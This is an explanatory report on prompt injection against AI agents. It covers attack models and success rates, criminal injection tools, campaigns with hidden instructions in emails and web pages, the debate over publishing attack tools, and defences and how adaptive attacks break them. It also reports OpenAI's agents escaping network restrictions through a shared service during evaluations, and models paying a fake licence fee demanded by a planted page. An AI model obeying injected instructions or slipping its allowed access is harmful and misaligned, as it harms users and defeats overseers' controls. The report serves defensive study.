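| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | All attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | All attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct | All attempts | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | All attempts | 0.21% |
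| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect | Estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, indirect | Estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The 84% and 0.05% figures count different things and involve different kinds of attack, so the drop between them doesn't measure progress. The indirect rates for Sol and Astra can be compared, and they fell by a factor of about 18. In Gray Swan's test, the improvement was only about threefold, although that test counts success over 15 attempts and used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

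GPT-Red's results probably overstate the newer models' resistance, since OpenAI trained them to resist this kind of attack. Luna failed on 2.94% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts, but on 36% of InjecAgent goals when Shilov and colleagues trained a new attack model against it. The tasks differed, so the gap is inexact, but it suggests that resisting one attack model gives limited protection against another that trains against the finished target.

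A low average success rate can also hide a type of attack that works much more often. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports only that this type works on Sol less than 10% of the time, which could still be far above Sol's average of 0.05%.

### More attacks, weaker defence

In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether training a model on a larger collection of generated attacks protects it better. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 simulated tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection in two ways: by having it imitate its own behaviour on clean documents, and by having it learn through trial and error. The two models and two training methods made four set-ups.

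Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. But PISmith's injections produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

The table shows how often attackers hijacked the trained models on 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each figure is the worst result from three attacks that the models had not trained on. The last column is for PIPETTE, an attack model that He and colleagues built.

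| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trial and error | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. In the other three set-ups, the results for RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

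The rates also overstate the danger on ordinary tasks. He and colleagues chose these 40 tasks because prewritten attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on them. They narrowed the set this way to save computation, since each of the stronger attacks could make about 250 attempts per task.

He and colleagues attribute PISmith's poor result partly to repetition. An attack model that finds a working technique can keep succeeding by rewording it for each new task. A detector trained on 7,000 such rewordings would still see only one technique. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. Wen and colleagues had already found that their attack model could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

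To check this explanation, He and colleagues used language models to identify the techniques in each collection and rate, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's rating on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE, which steers its attack model towards techniques it has not yet used, reached about 0.60. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that repetition explains the whole difference.

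PIPETTE's attack model also found the most attacks, succeeding on 70.54% of the practice tasks against Qwen3-4B. Finding many attacks is therefore compatible with a good defence if the attacks are varied.

Training on attacks can make an agent less useful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.21% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 15.46% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Some of the hijacking rates in the table may therefore be low because the agents stopped tasks too readily.

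PIPETTE includes its own training method, which teaches the agent to check outside material for instructions and to ask whether each planned action serves the user's request. After this training, the two small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks. The average success rate of prewritten attacks fell from 33.29% to 0.48% against Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% against Llama 3.1 8B.

Attacks that revised their text over about 250 attempts did better, hijacking PIPETTE's agents on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and attack. The highest rate was for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which the same attack had hijacked on 92.5% of the tasks before PIPETTE's training. The attacker was a small model with no instructions about PIPETTE, and He and colleagues did not train a new attack model against the finished agents. A stronger or better-informed attacker might succeed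 more often.

### Small rates over many attempts

VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates change over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

At Sol's rate of 0.05% for direct injections, 1,000 attempts give about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). At its rate of 3.77% for indirect injections, 18 attempts give a chance of roughly 50%.

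Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose that injections work 5% of the time on 1% of an agent's tasks and never work on the rest. The average success rate is again 0.05%. An attacker who aims 1,000 injections at one randomly chosen task has only about a 1% chance of success, because the task is probably safe. Spreading the injections over 1,000 randomly chosen tasks brings the chance back to 39%. An attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable needs only 14 attempts to have a slightly better than even chance of success.

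He and colleagues' results suggest that successes cluster this way. The table compares the results expected from 248 independent attempts with those of an attack that could make up to 248 attempts per task. SecOPD is another defence that trains the model.

| Target | Average success of prewritten attacks | Prediction for 248 independent attempts | Tasks hijacked within 248 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
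| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 13.48% | Almost 100% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 0.52% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE | 0.48% | 70% | 5% |

The comparison is rough because the repeated attack generated its own injections, some of which may have been weaker than the prewritten ones. But He and colleagues ran it on tasks chosen for being vulnerable, which should have raised the figures in the last column. SecOPD and PIPETTE also look equally good against prewritten attacks, yet the repeated attack hijacked six times as many tasks with SecOPD as with PIPETTE. Testing only single attempts would have missed this difference.

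The formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker never improves. Prewritten attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna, so the formula predicts no successes after any number of attempts. But the attack model that learned from Luna's replies succeeded on 36% of the goals.

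## Criminal use and the dispute over publishing attack tools

Anyone can download scanners such as garak, and the code for attack models such as RL-Hammer and PISmith. Whether this helps criminals more than defenders depends partly on what criminals already do with prompt injection. There is good evidence that they advertise tools for it and put injections in real emails and web pages, but evidence that agents obeyed those injections is much harder to find.

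### Tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes injection generators that criminals were advertising on closed forums in 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The generators produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint sells email security, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but it also wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use hidden instructions regularly or on a large scale.

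The calendar generator exploits programs that add an invitation to a calendar before the recipient accepts it. An agent that summarises upcoming meetings may then read the attacker's text even if the user has not clicked anything. An ordinary phishing invitation works only if the recipient follows a link.

The advertisements don't show that the generators work. Proofpoint examined samples from them and thought it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction in one PDF as the attacker intended, because of the instruction's position in the file. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to adopt injection because deceiving people still pays well, and expects more criminals to try it as companies give agents more to do.

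*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes a similar mixture of interest and doubt among forum members in early 2026. Some were advertising AI tools and trying to hire prompt engineers, while others dismissed AI and recommended human skill. Sophos did not check whether the advertised tools could do what their sellers claimed.

### Injections on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched for popular injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was a real injection, and had people review the results. Most of the early matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

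Many of the real injections were pranks, requests to recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI systems off a site. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no counts, so the increase could be a few injections or thousands.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did publish counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Results from two services that scan the internet for servers brought the total to 15,387.

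| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

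The rows add up to more than the total because some injections had several purposes. Site operators themselves placed 81% of the injections in the archive, so most of the injections reflect a dispute with the operators of AI systems that read their sites, rather than crime.

Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, but a search for known phrases will mostly find people who copied them. It will miss injections that are in other languages, disguised, or shown only to AI visitors. The counts are therefore a minimum, and they are least informative about careful criminals.

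Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the model received only the page's text, probably because this format removes the signs that a sentence was hidden from human readers. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The test did not involve complete agents, so it does not show how much harm the injections could do.

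The text of an injection may not reveal who wrote it or why. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer using the Chinese company's official command-line tool received error messages prompting his AI agent for his login name, the address of his project's code and the agent's instructions. An investigator could easily have taken these requests for data theft. Alibaba Cloud said they were a measure against automated abuse and that it would stop returning such prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and The Hacker News found no sign that any other user's agent had.

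### Attempts and successes

In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) report that almost all the prompt injections they see in real email attacks try to make an AI security tool classify the message as harmless. These are evasion attacks, like the scam page aimed at an AI advertisement reviewer. Scholten and Filar work at Sublime, which sells email security.

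Some of these emails hide a harmless passage, such as a love story, instead of instructions, using a font too small for people to see. Spammers similarly pad advertisements with innocent words. Wescott told IT Brew about seeing "a few dozen" different cases in one week, but had not seen the tactic work.

Other attempts target agents that can act. On 22 October 2026, Sublime detected emails with fake invoices for about $88,000, addressed mainly to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a hidden request for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message to an accounts payable address at the same company, where staff would expect invoices. The visible part of the email was an ordinary fraud aimed at the controller, so the scam could succeed even if no agent complied. In Sublime's tests, some models missed the hidden text, some repeated it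 in a summary, and some recognised it and recommended reporting the email.

Criminals have also built web pages for agents to find. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four made the payment. The other campaign promoted a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website. Two models judged the copy genuine, but no model did when Zscaler also provided the real site for comparison.

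None of these reports identifies a real victim whose agent followed the injected instructions. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection in May 2026. There may be more, because the best evidence of a successful attack is in the logs of the company that runs the agent, and that company may not notice the attack or may not disclose it.

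Darktrace, Proofpoint, Sublime, Zscaler and Unit 42 sell protection against attacks, so they have a commercial reason to describe the threat as serious. This makes their admissions that they have seen few successful attacks easier to believe. Unit 42 wrote that web-based injection was being "actively weaponized", but its evidence shows only attempts.

### Testing tools in criminal hands

None of these reports names garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo as a tool that criminals used. This is only weak evidence that criminals avoid them, because a finished injection doesn't show which program its author used to test it. A model provider might recognise a scanner's standard prompts in its logs, but a criminal's scan would look much like a customer's.

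Criminals use other security-testing tools. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes a warning from India's Computer Emergency Response Team about a group that used AI penetration-testing tools to automate break-ins at financial firms. These tools are meant to help companies find weaknesses in their own networks. India's cybercrime centre linked such attacks to unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees or more. The attackers got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers, not through prompt injection.

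On the forums that Sophos studied, one member recommended a free AI penetration-testing assistant on GitHub and encouraged others to explore criminal uses for legitimate tools. Another advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for security testers. Criminals had evidently obtained it even though it isn't free.

### The case for publishing

Public attack tools let defenders find out that a defence doesn't work before they rely on it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Many such papers test a defence only with old prompts or with general-purpose searches not adapted to it. A company that trusted the original figures might give an agent access to data and tools that the agent could not safely handle.

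Nasr and colleagues also follow the long-standing rule in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. On that assumption, keeping an attack secret only helps against people who cannot rediscover it.

Outsiders also need tools to check what developers report about their own models. For example, Shilov and colleagues used the published RL-Hammer method to attack GPT-5.6 Luna and succeeded far more often than OpenAI's private attack model, GPT-Red, although the tasks differed.

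Withholding tools would achieve little against simple attacks, because a prompt injection can be one sentence of plain English. People who cannot write one can apparently rent a tool that generates it.

### The case for restraint

Prewritten injections almost never work on well-defended models. Finding one that does takes skill or a lot of automated searching, and a trained attack model could provide both to people who lack them. GPT-Red found successful attacks in far more scenarios than human testers did.

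Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can usually wait for the maker to release a fix before they publish the attack. Prompt injection has no complete fix. Developers can train a new model to resist a particular attack, but people who have downloaded an older open model may keep using it for years, and nobody can withdraw a published tool.

Criminals have reused one idea from prompt injection research. Microsoft (2026) found a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to break up words that email filters look for. Injection researchers had popularised these characters as a way to hide instructions from people. Detections rose sharply on 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. At its height, the campaign sent millions of messages a weekday, according to The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used*.

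The timing makes it plausible, but not certain, that the phishers learned the trick from that research. If they did, they needed only a description of it, so keeping attack programs private would not have stopped them. A rule strict enough to stop them would have to cover ordinary research papers.

There is also evidence that reuse can be slow. Google searched the public web for the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025 and did not find significant numbers of them. A search for known phrases should be good at finding copies of published prompts, so this result is more convincing than Google's failure to find original attacks. The search did not cover email, where Sublime and Microsoft made their discoveries.

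### What to release

Garak's developers publish all of its code, prompts and detectors. As with Metasploit, the aim is to let everyone check their own systems for an attack that one person has found. The developers ask people to use garak only with permission, but they cannot enforce this once someone has downloaded it.

Nasr and colleagues describe their general method and print examples of successful attacks, at least one of them truncated. They argue that existing ideas, carefully adapted, are enough to break the defences, so their paper gives criminals less than a new kind of attack would. Nasr worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared, and other contributors worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the dispute over publishing attack tools is not simply between companies and independent researchers.

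OpenAI published GPT-Red's results and an outline of its training but withholds the model to keep it from criminals. When GPT-Red broke into the AI agent running an office vending machine, OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses so that new safeguards could be added. Withholding the model gives OpenAI a commercial advantage as well as a safety one, because only OpenAI can train its models on GPT-Red's attacks.

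How much a criminal would gain from GPT-Red depends on what public models can already do. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5, which was instructed to attack but had no special training, on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-Red succeeded on more tasks and generated less text. Ten tasks are too few to measure the difference well, but the result suggests that training made GPT-Red a better attacker than a criminal could get by instructing GPT-5.5.

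The case for publication is therefore stronger for garak's prompts than for GPT-Red. The prompts are easy to write and mostly fail against the best models, while GPT-Red took more computation than most criminals could afford. RL-Hammer and PISmith fall in between, because anyone can use their code but still has to train the attack model and, if the target is strong, send the target many queries.

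OpenAI could also let approved outsiders test their own systems with GPT-Red without giving them a copy. MLCommons has a similar arrangement for the detailed evidence behind its jailbreak benchmark. Access to GPT-Red would give more defenders a realistic test, but OpenAI would decide who could run it, including on its competitors' models.

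## Defences that train, instruct or screen the model

Nobody can keep injected instructions out of every email, web page and file that an agent reads, so most defences try to detect them or stop the model from obeying them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences of four kinds. Some add text to the prompt, some train the model, some use a separate detector to screen for injected instructions, and some run a hidden check for signs that the input has diverted the model.

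Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains an attacker's instruction to email a confidential price list to a stranger. Each kind of defence deals with this invoice differently.

### Marking and repeating trusted text

Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from outside material. For example, the application could wrap the invoice in markers, and the system prompt could include an instruction to treat everything between them as data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the employee's request after the invoice, so that the model reads the genuine request last and is less likely to lose track of it.

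Similar defences exist for jailbreaks. A self-reminder adds a note about the safety rules after the user's message. RPO automatically searches for the added text that best resists a collection of known attacks.

These defences are easy to add and can be used with any model, including one that a company only rents. But like any other label or warning in the prompt, the added text works only if the model acts on it.

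### Training the model to ignore foreign instructions

StruQ trains a model on inputs with separate parts for instructions and data. In some training examples, the data part contains an extra instruction, and the correct answer does not follow it. Meta-SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, one that follows an injected instruction and one that does not, to make the second kind more likely. Circuit Breakers trains models to resist jailbreaks.

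A model trained to resist attacks does not need defensive instructions in every prompt. However, training requires access to the weights, suitable data and computing power. It can also reduce the model's general ability, as Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*.

Nasr and colleagues compare these methods with training an image classifier on a fixed set of perturbed images. This protects the classifier much less than computing new attacks throughout training. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is closer to training with new attacks.

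### Detectors before and after the model

A detector can screen the invoice before it reaches the model, labelling it as an attack or as harmless, or it can check the model's output. Either kind of detector can be a set of rules or a trained classifier, and neither requires changing the model.

Rules look for wording typical of attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules in prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attack prompts from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data. They caught only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections, which lacked such wording.

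Trained classifiers are better at recognising reworded attacks. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a detector called Model Armor, whose design is secret. Classifiers also raise false alarms, especially when an innocent question about prompt injection uses the same vocabulary as an attack.

Some developers use a detector to decide which prompts need extra protection. Bayoumi and colleagues tried this against jailbreaks, and their classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so the researchers switched to protecting every prompt.

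Another defence has the model check its own reply in a new context that contains only the reply and an instruction to look for harm. The attacker's message is no longer there to influence the judgement, but the model can still miss harm it doesn't recognise.

### Hidden checks

DataSentinel tests a document before the main model uses it. It gives a separate model the document together with a secret key, and asks that model to repeat the key and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the key, the document has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the document as unsafe.

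MELON looks for actions that don't depend on the user's request. It runs the agent once with that request and records the tool calls. It then runs the agent again on the same documents, but replaces the request with a neutral one to summarise them. In the invoice example, a request for a summary gives the agent no reason to email anything, so if it tries to send the price list in both runs, the instruction must have come from the invoice.

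Both checks rely on the attacker not knowing what the hidden test looks like. That is a weak assumption when the method is public, although an operator can still hide details such as the key.

### The re-test of twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attack: gradient search, a trained attack model, and a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote promising prompts. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system.

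The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, compared with success rates near zero in most of the original papers.

| Defence | Kind | Threat | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | 98% |
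| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detection | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detection | Prompt injection | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

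Static and adaptive attacks differed most clearly on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Its prewritten attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate was 2% for the prewritten attacks and 96% for the adaptive search. The attack model AutoInject succeeded only about 22% of the time against a version of Meta-SecAlign, so the strength of the attacker can matter as much as the choice of defence.

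Human competitors also produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show which defence was strongest. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the competitors succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the competitors, since a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

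The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences either, because the researchers generally followed each original paper's own test. They also don't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, when searching for ways past detectors, could see each detector's confidence score, which a real operator might hide. Like the classifier re-tests of 2018 and 2020, the study shows that the original evidence for the defences was too weak.

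### Why fixed tests give better results

A fixed test contains a limited number of attacks, and a defence can do well by recognising the patterns they share. One of Munirathinam's detectors looked for sudden changes of writing style within a document. It scored perfectly on an artificial test set released with the project, but missed all 30 injections in a set of 50 business documents that nobody had used to design it. A combination of detectors, without the trained classifier, found 22 of the 30.

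Fixed tests also give the attacker only one try. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the effect of this limit by running fixed and adaptive jailbreak tests against two small open models. They sent one prepared prompt for each of 300 harmful requests in the fixed test, and let another language model make up to ten attempts at each request in the adaptive test. Their layered defence combined Spotlighting, a self-reminder and the output check. The table shows the share of requests on which attacks succeeded against one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

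| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The attacker's first attempts did about as well as the fixed prompts, so the difference came from its later attempts. Most of that difference didn't depend on reading the model's replies. An attacker that learned only that its previous attempt had failed still beat the layered defence on 41 of 100 sampled requests. A defence that does well in a single-attempt test can therefore fail against an attacker that simply keeps trying.

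### Ordinary-looking instructions and false alarms

Harmful instructions are also hard to detect because they can look completely ordinary. A colleague and an attacker might use identical words to ask for a report to be sent to a new address. The requests would differ only in who wrote them and whether the user wanted the report sent. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could not catch them without also flagging many more harmless documents.

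A trained detector usually gives each document a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents. If an agent reads 10,000 documents a day and ten contain injections, a detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about 100 harmless documents. More than 90% of its alarms will be false, and staff may begin to ignore them.

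Adding detectors can increase false alarms, just as lowering the threshold does. When Munirathinam added a detector that recognises reworded attack phrases, the false-alarm rate on 339 harmless texts rose from 0.9% to 3.8%. These texts included words common in attacks by design, so the rate on everyday documents should be lower.

The layered defence of Bayoumi and colleagues also made models refuse more harmless questions. The test used 250 safe questions that resembled harmful ones and 200 harmful questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence raised false refusals from 9.6% to 19.6%, or 25 more questions, but added only three correct refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, it added 44 false refusals and three correct ones. Both models already refused most of the openly harmful questions, so the defence helped mainly against disguised requests.

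### Value against less determined attackers

Defences that fail against an adaptive attacker can still stop people who copy old attacks. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts against each of several leading models with fixed templates, such as encoded requests and role-play, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that involved revising the prompt after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions. AI4I tested jailbreaks rather than indirect injections, but most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web also came from a few templates.

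Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for this purpose, provided that nobody relies on them alone. Detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. The layered defence also gave some protection against a persistent attacker, who succeeded on 45.0% of requests within ten attempts instead of 74.3%. An attacker who needs more attempts spends more money and gives the operator more chances to notice.

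Evidence is mixed on whether combining several detectors makes evasion much harder. In one of Munirathinam's tests, a revised attack reduced a single detector's success from 100% to zero. The full set of detectors still caught all 20 revised inputs, but the attacker had tailored them only to the single detector. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

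### Injection rates for current models

Leading developers now train their models against prompt injections and often add detectors. Their published results vary with the number of attempts, the type of task and the safeguards in use. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack on a restricted coding task failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

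Later models did much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes an outside test by Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, covering coding, other tool use and graphical interfaces. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra's result from OpenAI's system card, based on a similar Gray Swan test with a slightly different number of attacks.

| Model | Attempts | Safeguards against injection | Attacker's success |
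|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | Off | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | Off | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | Off | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Public version, which may include some | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison. Most of the others had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 was again most vulnerable when using graphical interfaces, with a rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

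Fable 5.1's result partly reflects an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Gray Swan ran the test with Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests switched on, and the filters passed 23% of the runs to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. The rates are almost the same, but five successes are too few for a precise comparison.

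A bigger limitation is that the attacks were fixed. People wrote them in competitions against other models, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several targets. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because competitors tailored attacks to them. It left those models out of the comparison. Fable 5.1's 1.0% therefore measures how well it resists attacks designed for other models. An attacker who could revise injections against Fable 5.1 would probably do better.

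Anthropic's products include detectors that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. The Gray Swan test measured Fable 5.1's rates without these detectors, so users may be safer against copied attacks than the benchmark suggests, though the test doesn't show by how much.

OpenAI reports a different measure for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October the model scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The second failure rate would be comparable with Gray Swan's figure only if both tests used the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

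Improvement on one kind of input doesn't guarantee improvement on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But the card describes a regression, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as weaker resistance to malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation.

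Pasted text is a difficult case because it arrives as part of the user's message. If an employee copies a supplier's email into the chat, a model trained to give users' instructions priority over text from tools may treat instructions in the email as the employee's. A detector that inspects only tool output would not check the email.

Smaller models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Companies that use cheap models to read large numbers of documents need this resistance as much as users of the most capable models do.

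OpenAI wrote in July that its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. The security company PromptArmor built a harder test from long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. *FrontierBreach*, the company's paper, describes the test as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but one confirmed success is enough to show that a perfect score on other tests does not make a model immune.

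## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

Adaptive attackers have got past most detectors and trained defences. Some developers therefore assume that a model will sometimes follow an injected instruction, and use ordinary software to limit the harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares this approach to how an operating system treats programs. The model may request any action, but a separate program called a reference monitor checks each request against a written policy and refuses any that break it. The monitor applies fixed rules, so wording that misleads the model has no effect on the monitor's decisions.

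One objection is that capable agents will find gaps in the rules. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal evaluations. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network connections, but they reached the internet through a shared service meant for downloading software. No outside attacker directed them, but an injected instruction could send an agent through a similar gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to incomplete enforcement. A monitor protects a system only if every action must pass through it, which is hard to arrange when agents share large, general-purpose services.

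### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an agent that is reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to make payments from a company's account, because the stranger can't. The rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

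David C also advises developers to log tool calls, because an attacker's failed attempts may show up in the logs. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents with limited powers. In the strictest, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. For example, a shop's chatbot could send customers a link to their last order, and nothing written in the order could influence the chatbot. Another design gives each document to a separate model that may only answer a set question, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the system handles other documents.

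These designs suit applications with a narrow purpose. A general assistant needs different permissions for each request, so it needs a new policy each time. A language model could draft one from the user's request, but checking that the policy matches the user's intentions is an unsolved research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. A monitor also needs exact definitions, but the meaning of terms like "sensitive data" depends on context.

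### CaMeL step by step

Least privilege also does little when a task needs both a dangerous permission and an outsider's document. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to read them and move money. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the agent do both but keeps the documents away from the model that plans the work. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023.

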